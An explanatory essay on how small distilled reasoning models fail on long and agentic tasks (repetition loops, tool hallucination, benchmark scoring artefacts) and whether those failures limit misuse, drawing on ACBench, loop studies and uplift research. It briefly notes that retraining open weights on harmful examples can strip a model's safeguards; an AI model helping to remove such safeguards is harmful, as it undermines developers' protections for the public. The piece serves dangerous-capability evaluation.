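# How small distilled reasoning models fail on long and agentic tasks, and whether those failures limit misuse

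## Distilled reasoning models and the claim to be tested

A distilled reasoning model is a language model, usually a small one, that learned to reason step by step from text written by a larger model. Since January 2025, companies and university groups have released many of them, most free to download and some small enough to run on a good desktop computer. They do well on competition mathematics and other problems that end after one answer. By most reports, they do worse on longer tasks, where they repeat themselves, keep reasoning when they should act, misuse tools and recover badly from mistakes. Some people who test models for dangerous abilities think this suggests that the failures limit what a malicious user could do. That may be true for some harms but not others.

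### Teacher, student and trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. A reasoning model works the same way but is trained to work through the problem in writing before it answers. This written work, called the reasoning trace, is often thousands of tokens long.

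In distillation, a teacher model writes reasoning traces and answers for a large collection of problems, and a student model trains on them. These collections range from about 10,000 examples to more than a million, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The student begins as an existing language model, called the starting model, which has already learned grammar, facts and a good deal of mathematics.

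Training goes through the collection trace by trace. The student receives the problem and the opening of the teacher's trace, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The training program looks up the probability of the token the teacher in fact wrote, and nudges the student's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so as to raise it. *MI-Distillation* (2026) gives the objective as the log-probability of each whole trace given its problem, summed over the collection. Spelled out token by token, the student minimises

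$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_{\theta}\left(r_{i,t}\mid q_i,\ r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is a problem, $r_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's trace for it, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the teacher's text was least expected.

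The formula doesn't check whether an answer is correct. It gives the final number of a solution the same weight as any other token, and correctness affects training only if the developers first discard traces that fail an exact-match check or a unit test. During training, the student also always continues from the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, which it hasn't practiced. Researchers developed on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades each token, partly to close this gap. Trainers also typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, as *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) notes, so the student never sees how the longest ones end. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that students can pick up the teacher's long and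 unnecessary reasoning along with its useful habits.

Developers could skip the traces and train on questions and answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares the two methods for Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with three billion parameters (weights). On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model got 0.76% right before any fine-tuning, 3.43% after training on question-answer pairs, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on traces from three commercial models. The score before fine-tuning was so low that part of the gain probably comes from the student learning to lay out an answer, but the pairs could have taught it that too, and they hardly helped. Traces added much less on the harder MATH set, where the model got 11.25% right after training on pairs and between 12.09% and 16.33% after training on traces.

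### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known student models come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which released them in January 2025 along with their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The teacher has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built the students' training set. It sampled several answers per problem from an intermediate version of the teacher, kept only the correct ones, and discarded reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The company added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, for a total of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each.

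DeepSeek trained six starting models on this set, going through it two or three times. It did not then train them with reinforcement learning, although its researchers thought that doing so could improve them substantially.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
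| Student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems in the 2024 set. Averaged over DeepSeek's 64 attempts at each problem, the smallest student model solves between eight and nine, and the 32B student about 22. GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model that does not write long traces, solves about three. These scores drew attention to the student models. Distillation also gave much better results for the compute used. When DeepSeek instead trained the 32B starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning,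 that model reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the 32B student.

The small models do less well in the table's other columns. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. The 1.5B student scores 33.8%, well below GPT-4o. It also trails GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The training data may partly explain this, since about half of the samples were mathematics and little more than 1% were other science. Presumably the model is also too small to store many facts, even though traces can show it a method.

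All three tests end with a single answer, as does nearly every sample in the training set, which averages 1.0 exchanges per sample. DeepSeek's researchers caution that this may limit R1 in multi-turn conversations. They also acknowledge that R1, as released, could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. The models distilled from R1 were therefore trained on almost no examples of acting, seeing the result and acting again. This is a reason to expect trouble on longer tasks, but not a measurement of it. The scores on agent benchmarks come from other groups.

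### What an agentic task asks for

In an agentic task, the model acts through tools over several turns and sees the result of each action. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In a routine example, a small calendar program has twelve automated tests, and one fails. The harness sends the model an instruction to make all twelve pass and gives it three tools, one each for running the tests, opening a file and editing a file.

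1. The model runs the tests. Eleven pass. The test for February 2000 expected 29 days and got 28.
2. The model opens the calendar file. The code treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, except those divisible by 100.
3. The model deletes the exception. The harness confirms the edit and returns nothing else.
4. The model runs the tests again. February 2000 now passes, but February 1900, which passed before, fails: the test expected 28 days and got 29.
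5. The model puts the exception back and adds that years divisible by 400 are leap years after all.
6. The model runs the tests a third time. All twelve pass. It reports the fix and stops.

A good programmer would have gone straight to the 400-year rule, but the detour is instructive because competition problems contain nothing like it. The decisive fact at turn 4 comes from outside the model, which could not have found it by reasoning longer about the year 2000. The model has to read the result and change its plan accordingly. By turn 5, only the record of earlier turns shows that the deleted line existed and that the model removed it, so the model must keep track of what it has done. The mistake at turn 3 wastes only two turns if the model connects the new failure with its own edit. If it treats February 1900 as an unrelated bug, it may patch that year alone and keep patching. The model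 also has to decide when to stop, since stopping after turn 3 would be premature and any edit after turn 6 could only do damage.

In an AIME problem, the model receives all the information at the start, nothing outside the trace changes while it works, and the task ends when it answers. The model can make and correct mistakes along the way, as R1's traces often show, but these are mistakes in its own algebra rather than in its reading of an error message.

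Larger models also struggle with long tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found AI systems in general less reliable on projects with many steps, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A student model's failure at turn 4 is therefore not enough to show that distillation caused it.

### Open weights and uplift

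DeepSeek released the students as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own hardware. As the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, the developer then cannot monitor use, withdraw the copies or ensure that they receive safety updates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason that developers' tests before release are so important.

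Anyone who has the weights can also keep training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards, so an evaluator has to assume that the refusals are gone and assess what the model can do without them. A user can also try to train away failures of competence, such as repetition loops.

The evaluator ultimately wants to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what other available means would give. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents inconsistent uses of the term. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the term in relation to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences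 between versions of a model.

A way of measuring it comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They divide the performance of people who have the model by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search:

$$U = \frac{\text{person with model}}{\text{person without model}}$$

A ratio of 5 can mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio should be reported with both percentages. For a small student model, a fair comparison must also include larger open models among the "other available means", because anyone can download them just as freely.

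Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a third condition besides these, in which the model works alone. An agentic benchmark measures only this third condition. Uplift concerns a person and a model working together, and the person may be able to do the steps that the model gets wrong.

### The claim in three premises

Short knowledge tests overstate what a model can carry through, so evaluators have good reason to find the argument from failure appealing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compares earlier human studies. In one, on computer-based tasks, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with large commercial models as without. In another, a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, the gain was little more than a modest benefit at intermediate stages. The tasks and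 participants differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an evaluator who sees a 7B student model do well on an exam is right to wonder whether it could finish a project, and the known tendency of such models to get stuck in loops seems to suggest that it could not.

It is an answer only with three premises in place:

1. The student fails on long tasks.
2. The failures survive a serious attempt to remove them.
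3. The harm in question needs the abilities that fail.

A limit on risk follows only if all three hold. If each has an 80% probability of holding and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 51%.

The first premise is the easiest to test but also the easiest to get wrong, because a badly configured harness can make a capable model look incapable. Testing the second takes more than observing the released models. DeepSeek left out a training stage that it expected to help, so the distilled models as released are poor evidence of how good they could become. OpenAI tested this directly for its open gpt-oss models by training them adversarially, as a hostile user might, and reported that they stayed below its high capability thresholds. OpenAI ran that test itself, and the result doesn't carry over to other developers' models. Such a test also can't rule out improvement,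 because a failed attempt to repair a model shows only that one team with one budget didn't manage it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the harm, so an evaluator has to check it case by case. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model, which in practice means stating who the person is, what resources they have and what they want to achieve. A fraudster who wants one convincing letter needs only one good answer, and it doesn't matter whether the model could repair a calendar program, but someone who wants the model to work unattended for hours needs almost everything that the six turns above required.

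If a premise is false, the argument fails, but that doesn't make the model dangerous. A 1.5B student model that scores 33.8% on graduate-level science may lack the knowledge to be of much help, whether or not it loops.

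## Comparing the student with the right models

DeepSeek's 7B student finished none of 270 agentic tasks in a 2025 benchmark. The score alone doesn't show that distillation caused the failure. The student's starting model might also have finished none, or the tasks might be too hard for any model with seven billion parameters. An evaluator has to test other models on the same tasks to tell these possibilities apart.

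### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the student's scores with those of its starting model shows the effect of distillation, because the two models have the same size and early training and differ only in the training on traces. However, many starting models have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so part of the student's apparent gain may come only from answering in the requested form. A better control is the same starting model after a similar amount of training on data without traces, like the Llama model trained on question-answer pairs in *The Distillation Game*.

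Testing the teacher shows what the student failed to learn. If DeepSeek-R1 can't do a task, the student could learn little about it from R1's traces. If R1 does the task well, the student has missed something, although some gap would exist between any two models that differ nearly a hundredfold in parameter count.

Comparing the student with an ordinary model of the same size, one not trained on reasoning traces, shows how much of the student's failure is due to its size. If both have seven billion parameters and the student scores 1% where the ordinary model scores 30%, a model of that size is large enough to score 30%. A weakness that only the student has does not limit misuse, because the ordinary model is just as easy to download.

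Evaluators sometimes use the ordinary model as a stand-in for the starting model. Write $S$ for the student's score, $B$ for the starting model's and $O$ for the ordinary model's. Then

$$S - O = (S - B) + (B - O)$$

and only the first bracket is the effect of distillation. The second is the difference between two models that existed before any distillation took place. It is zero only if they score the same.

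### What ACBench found

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, compared three of DeepSeek's students with ordinary models on a collection of tests called ACBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their main interest was compression, such as storing a model's weights at lower precision (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). The distilled models were a side question. Four of the tests produced the results that matter most here:

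- T-Eval tests tool use in separate pieces, such as making a plan, choosing a tool and reviewing the outcome of a call. It has 23,305 test cases, built from 553 annotated requests and 15 tools.
- In WorfBench, the model writes a workflow, which is a plan laid out as a graph of steps, and a program compares it with a reference plan. The F1 score combines the share of the model's steps that match the reference with the share of the reference's steps that the model included.
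- In AgentBoard, the model acts over several turns in a simulated environment. Dong and colleagues used five environments: planning games (PDDL), text adventures (Jericho), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and two sets of tool tasks. The progress rate gives credit for subgoals that the model reached, and the success rate counts only finished tasks.
- In LongGenBench, the model has to produce one long response to questions from GSM8K, the school word problems, or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

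| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary) | 7B student | 1.5B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Eval, overall | 70.0% | 43.6% | 25.2% | 27.3% |
| WorfBench, F1 | 44% | 20% | 43% | 28% |
| PDDL, progress | 33.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool-Query, progress | 44.0% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Tool-Operation, progress | 20.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| ScienceWorld, progress | 26.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
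| Jericho, progress | 8.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| LongGenBench, GSM8K | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| LongGenBench, MMLU | 64.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Of these tests, only AgentBoard consists of agentic tasks. Its success rates work out to 30 of 270 tasks finished by Qwen2.5-7B and none by any student. With no successes in 270 attempts, a student's true rate could still be about 1%. Size doesn't explain the students' failures, since a quantized copy of the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B, with less than half the parameters of the 7B student, made 23% progress on PDDL.

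The gap varied more on other benchmarks. On T-Eval, the 7B student scored 9.2% on reviewing, against 74.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 22.8% against 66.7% on planning in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. But when it could answer in ordinary text, the student did slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B at understanding (66.7% against 62.4%). On LongBench, a set of tests on long documents, the student came fairly close on trivia questions (78.4 against 85.2) but scored only 1.0 on a synthetic retrieval task, against 98.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

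Some of these scores probably don't measure skill. The review part of T-Eval is multiple choice, and with ten options or fewer, guessing should on average beat 9.2%. The 7B student also solves more than half of the AIME competition problems in DeepSeek's tests, so weak arithmetic can't explain a score of zero on school arithmetic. The ordinary models have similarly odd scores. When Dong and colleagues pruned about half the weights of Mistral-7B, its review score rose from 1.8% to 77.8%. One method of quantizing Qwen2.5-7B raised its score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, from 10.8 to 54.5. Damaging a model doesn't teach it to review tool calls, so the damage probably changed the form of the answers to one the scoring program could read.

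The students' collapse on AgentBoard is consistent across five environments and three models, too consistent to dismiss on these grounds. But the exact size of each drop is much less certain than the decimal places imply.

### A different starting model

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the 7B student's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. Dong and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe Qwen2.5-7B as the "undistilled" version of the student. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) shows how specialised the Qwen2.5-Math models are: the instruction-tuned 7B version scores 83.6% on the MATH set, against 52.9% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general model of the previous generation.

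The 32-point gap on PDDL is $S - O$. Separating the effect of distillation from the choice of starting model requires $B$, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which ACBench doesn't include. If that model makes 30% progress on PDDL, distillation destroyed nearly all of an existing ability. If it makes 3%, it had little ability to lose, and most of the gap comes from starting with a mathematics model. Such a model is probably worse with tools than a general one, which would make the true effect of distillation smaller than the reported drop, but this is a guess that testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B would check.

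The 1.5B student has the same problem, since it started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The 8B student started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, but the ACBench results include no scores for an ordinary Llama of that size to compare it with.

DeepSeek's larger students offer a better comparison. The 14B and 32B students started from the general models Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and Dong and colleagues have already tested ordinary models with those names. The 14B model scored 77.5% on T-Eval, and the two models had workflow F1 scores of 69% and 72%. Dong and colleagues didn't test the two students. Testing them would take little effort and come much closer to a real before-and-after test. The evaluator would have to check which releases were used, because Qwen publishes both raw and instruction-tuned versions, and the difference between them could be large on a tool-use test.

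### Decoding and prompts

Even with the right starting model, a comparison can go wrong because of how the evaluator runs the models. One setting to check is temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Dong and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for "fairness and reproducibility" and mention no exception for the agent tasks.

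DeepSeek's researchers advise against greedy decoding for models that write long traces because they found that it led to more repetition and to scores that varied widely between saved versions of a model. They tested their own students at temperature 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and averaged the results of 4 to 64 answers to each question. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose models build on the 7B and 14B students, uses the same settings and allows up to 32,768 tokens per answer. ACBench therefore ran the students with a setting that their developer had found harmful and that is known to cause loops. The published results do not show how many of the students' 270 failures were such loops.

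The prompt template is harder to check. A chat template is the pattern of markers the harness uses to show a model where the user's message ends and its own turn begins. Each model is trained on a particular pattern, so another model's template makes it continue text in a format that wasn't in its training. A student may need a different template even from its own starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) runs Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a template for Qwen's mathematics models, but runs the DeepSeek student made from it with the student's own chat template. Dong and colleagues don't give the templates they used.

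DeepSeek's researchers report that few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, consistently makes R1 worse. They recommend describing the problem and the output format directly. LongGenBench relies on worked examples, which may partly explain why the students score close to zero on it. A limit on output length could also lower their scores, because a student can write thousands of tokens in its trace before it begins to answer.

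Running every model under identical settings favours the models that cope best with those settings. An evaluator can instead run each model as its developer recommends, which is closer to what a determined user would do. The two methods measure different things, so an evaluator who has the time should run both and report the scores side by side.

The evaluator should also report how many answers the scoring program couldn't read. Suppose a student scores 20% on 100 tasks, but the program could read only 25 of its answers. The student got 20 of those 25 right, so its problem may be formatting, which a user could fix in an afternoon or get around by reading the answers himself.

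### Why the smallest student did better on workflows

On WorfBench, the 1.5B student scored 43%, against 20% for the 7B student and 28% for the 8B. The 1.5B and 7B students are an unusually good pair to compare because both started from Qwen mathematics models of the same generation, and DeepSeek trained both on the same 800,000 samples. They differ in little besides size, yet the smaller one scored more than twice as high. Dong and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine how well distillation works.

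The scores for WorfBench's six groups of tasks give a better idea of what happened:

| Task group | Qwen2.5-1.5B (ordinary, quantized) | 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary, quantized) | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 54% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| Lumos | 68% | 56% | 56% | 1% |
| Operating system | 79% | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| ToolAlpaca | 50% | 32% | 2% | 15% |
| ToolBench | 51% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
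| WebShop (online shopping) | 75% | 73% | 74% | 0% |
| Average | 63% | 43% | 44% | 20% |

The 7B student matches the 1.5B student on operating-system tasks and beats it on ToolBench, so it isn't a uniformly worse planner. It loses overall because it scores zero or nearly zero on three of the six groups, including WebShop, where the other three models in the table score between 73% and 75%. A model that was only bad at planning would probably get some of the steps right.

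The ordinary models show the same reversal. Qwen2.5-1.5B beats Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points, almost entirely because the 7B model scores next to nothing on ToolAlpaca and ToolBench. Distillation can't be responsible for that. (The scores for the ordinary models come from quantized copies, since Dong and colleagues list no uncompressed runs for these two models on WorfBench. This probably matters little, as quantization cost the 32B model at most three points.)

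Most likely, some models wrote their plans in a form that the scoring program couldn't match with the reference, and this happened to different models on different tasks. Alternatively, the larger student may have absorbed more of the teacher's style and so moved further from the short, structured output that the test requires. A model stuck in a loop would also score zero. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but reading twenty of the 7B student's WebShop outputs probably would. Until someone does that, the workflow result is weak evidence about planning. The smaller student's lead doesn't carry over to T-Eval, where it trails the 7B student by 18 points.

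### Later comparisons

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested DeepSeek's students on a narrower skill, knowing when not to use a tool. They wrote 296 requests that each needed one particular tool, then withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged the responses, counting it as a hallucination if the model invented a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

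With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 34.8% of requests and DeepSeek's 7B student on 74.3%. This pair has the same flaw as ACBench's, because the student wasn't trained from that model. The Llama pair is better matched, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 8B student were both trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Their rates were 62.5% and 96.3%. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Meta's instruction tuning may have made the Instruct model less prone to hallucinate than the base model. When an irrelevant tool was present, both Llama models hallucinated on nearly every request, so that version of the test doesn't show a difference between them.

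Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that can be switched on and off. Because the weights stay the same, this isolates the effect of writing a trace. With an irrelevant tool present, thinking raised the 8B model's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests out of 296, which could easily be chance. The 32B model's rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is linked to hallucination regardless of the training method. Thinking raised the rate in all four comparisons, but mostly by far less than the increases in the distilled pairs, so writing a trace is unlikely to explain all of the students' failures.

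Reasoning can help on complete tasks. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised its score on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 to 25.8 points. On one of them, ALFWorld, where the model carries out household tasks in a text environment, it still occasionally got stuck in a loop with an appliance door while reasoning. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, reasoning made almost no difference on a set of retail customer-service tasks. These results show that reasoning before acting doesn't necessarily make a model a worse agent, although they don't compare a student with its starting model. This suggests that the way DeepSeek's students learned to reason may explain their weakness as agents.

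### A weak teacher or too little capacity

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations for the students' poor results. One is that DeepSeek-R1 had little training in using tools and carrying out practical tasks, so it had no such skills to pass on. The other is that a small model has limited capacity, and training that favours mathematics pushes out abilities such as function calling.

Good evidence supports the idea that the teacher was weak. R1 as released could not use tools, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that its structured output was worse than that of existing models, which fits the students' trouble with JSON. They also say they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 still scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary model. But DeepSeek ran that test with Agentless,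 a framework that guides the model through a fixed procedure, so the score doesn't show whether R1 could have chosen its own actions. ACBench has no results for R1.

A weak teacher explains why a student would fail to gain a skill, but not why it would lose one it already had. If the student lost a skill, training must have overwritten it, which could happen with any teacher whose examples leave that skill out. If the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, never had the skill, there was no loss to explain. This is another reason to test that model before arguing about causes.

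The capacity explanation predicts that larger students should lose less. ACBench provides little evidence either way, because all its students have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest did best on workflows. An experiment by Yin and colleagues gives some evidence against the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to reason before each tool call, and compared the model before and after. Its score on a multi-turn test of tool calling rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points. Its hallucination rate with no tools available also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2%. Evidently a 7B model has room to learn to reason and to call tools better. But the training was about tools, so it didn't force the model to trade these skills against competition mathematics, as Dong and colleagues have in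 mind.

To separate the explanations, a research group could train two students from each of two starting models, one small and one large, in the same family. One student would learn from text-only traces and the other from a teacher that uses tools, with the same problems and number of training tokens. The group would then test all four students and both starting models on mathematics and agentic tasks, at the recommended decoding settings.

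If the teacher was the problem, the small student trained by the tool-using teacher should improve on agentic tasks and stay as good at mathematics. If capacity was the problem, that student should improve on agentic tasks but get worse at mathematics, while the large student does well at both. If the text-only students of both sizes do worse on agentic tasks than their starting models, the training has overwritten some of what they could already do, and using a larger model doesn't prevent that.

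Parts of this design already exist. *Agentic-R1* (2025) describes a student with two teachers, one that uses tools and one that reasons only in text. In *From Collaboration to Capability* (2026), students based on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct learn from a teacher's Python calls and their results, then use the same Python interface in testing. That study also includes DeepSeek's 14B student, but with tools disabled. Comparing the two would therefore mix the effect of the teaching with the effects of tool access and a large difference in size. The missing comparison is with a student of the same size and starting model that learned from text alone and has the same tools in the test.

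## Testing for repetition loops

The ACBench results don't show how many of the students' failures were repetition loops. A short program can count loops by searching a response for text that recurs. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted loops this way for nine open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They then trained small models on an artificial task to find out what causes the loops.

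### What counts as a loop

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. They gave each model the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, for a total of 1,200 responses per model at each temperature. Responses could be up to 30,000 tokens long. They kept each developer's default top-p and used no repetition penalty (a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared), so only the temperature changed.

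Looser thresholds would have given very different loop rates at temperature 0:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times (standard) | 10 tokens, 10 times (loose) | 30 tokens, 60 times (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| R1 student, 7B | 49% | 74% | 41% |
| R1 student, 8B | 54% | – | 41% |
| R1 student, 32B | 37% | 64% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% | 9% |
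| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | – | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | – | 42% |

The loose test flags almost half of QwQ-32B's responses as looping. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the loose test had flagged and found that nearly all were false positives. A long algebraic expression can easily appear ten times in a sound derivation.

The strict test misses some real loops. Sixty repetitions fit into 30,000 tokens only if the repeated passage is shorter than about 500 tokens, which may be why the 32B student's rate drops so much. The standard test misses loops whose repeated passage is longer than about 1,580 tokens, or about 210 tokens if an evaluator caps responses at 4,000 tokens.

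Tests of this kind miss a model that keeps repeating the same argument in new words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes models that spend thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek's 14B student repeated itself in meaning before it began repeating itself word for word. Evaluators should therefore treat the measured loop rate as a lower bound on how often the model stops making progress.

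Rates from different groups are also hard to compare because they define loops differently. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, count a loop when a passage of at least four tokens appears five times in a row and the repeats cover at least 60 tokens in total. A much shorter loop can meet this definition.

### Which models loop

All nine models loop at temperature 0, and they loop less as the temperature rises. DeepSeek's smaller students loop more often than its larger ones, with the 1.5B model looping in 76% of responses, the 7B model in 49%, and the 32B model in 37%. The pattern holds between the 1.5B and 7B students, whose starting models are more alike.

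Pipis and colleagues compared students with their teacher using OpenThinker3, a family of models trained on traces from Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B. They didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues infer that this one learned them imperfectly. That inference seems sound, but the teacher has about twenty times as many parameters, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the student's smaller size.

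Microsoft's Phi-4 models allow the before-and-after comparison that ACBench lacked. Phi-4 is an ordinary model and barely loops. Microsoft trained it further on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini to make Phi-4-reasoning, which is the same size but loops in 43% of responses. Phi-4 had a limit of 14,000 tokens, which gave it less room to loop, although Pipis and colleagues partly made up for this by lowering the threshold to ten repetitions. The most likely reason for the increase is that reasoning traces contain a lot of restating and backtracking, which a student model can copy. A light round of reinforcement learning, which produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus, made no real difference to the looping.

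Most models also loop more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems for each model by its accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared loop rates at temperature 0 on the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of the easy ones and 51% of the hard ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy ones. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it, which happens more often on problems they can solve.

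At temperature 0, the 20 responses to a problem are nearly identical, because only small numerical differences separate the runs. The effective sample is therefore closer to 60 problems than to 1,200 responses, and a loop rate of 30% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The differences between small and large students are much bigger than that, but the two-point difference between the Phi-4 reasoning models is smaller. The main patterns also held on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where smaller models looped more and students looped more than their teacher.

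Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, they found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. Their results for individual models and types of loop are closer to those of Pipis and colleagues. Among DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, the looping rate fell with size, from 62% of tasks at 7B to 56% at 14B and 50% at 32B. Many of the loops were cycles of digits, which ordinary models produced about as often. Loops of repeated sentences were much more specific to the distilled models. Four of DeepSeek's original distilled models produced them on 25% to 45% of tasks, compared with less than 3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned models.

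The best evidence for Duan and colleagues' view is a later distilled model from DeepSeek, based on Qwen3-8B. It looped on 15% of the tasks, while Qwen's own reasoning version of Qwen3-8B looped on 29%. Distilled models evidently don't always loop often, so an evaluator can't infer a model's loop rate from the fact that it was distilled.

### When the next step is hard to learn

In one AIME 2025 problem, the letters A to L are grouped at random into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. The next step required an insight, for instance that no pair can consist of two letters after G, but the model kept restating the alphabetical-order rule until it ran out of tokens.

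Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. At temperature 0, the student fell back into the loop all five times, while the teacher, QwQ-32B, escaped every time and sometimes solved the problem. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check for the key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's.

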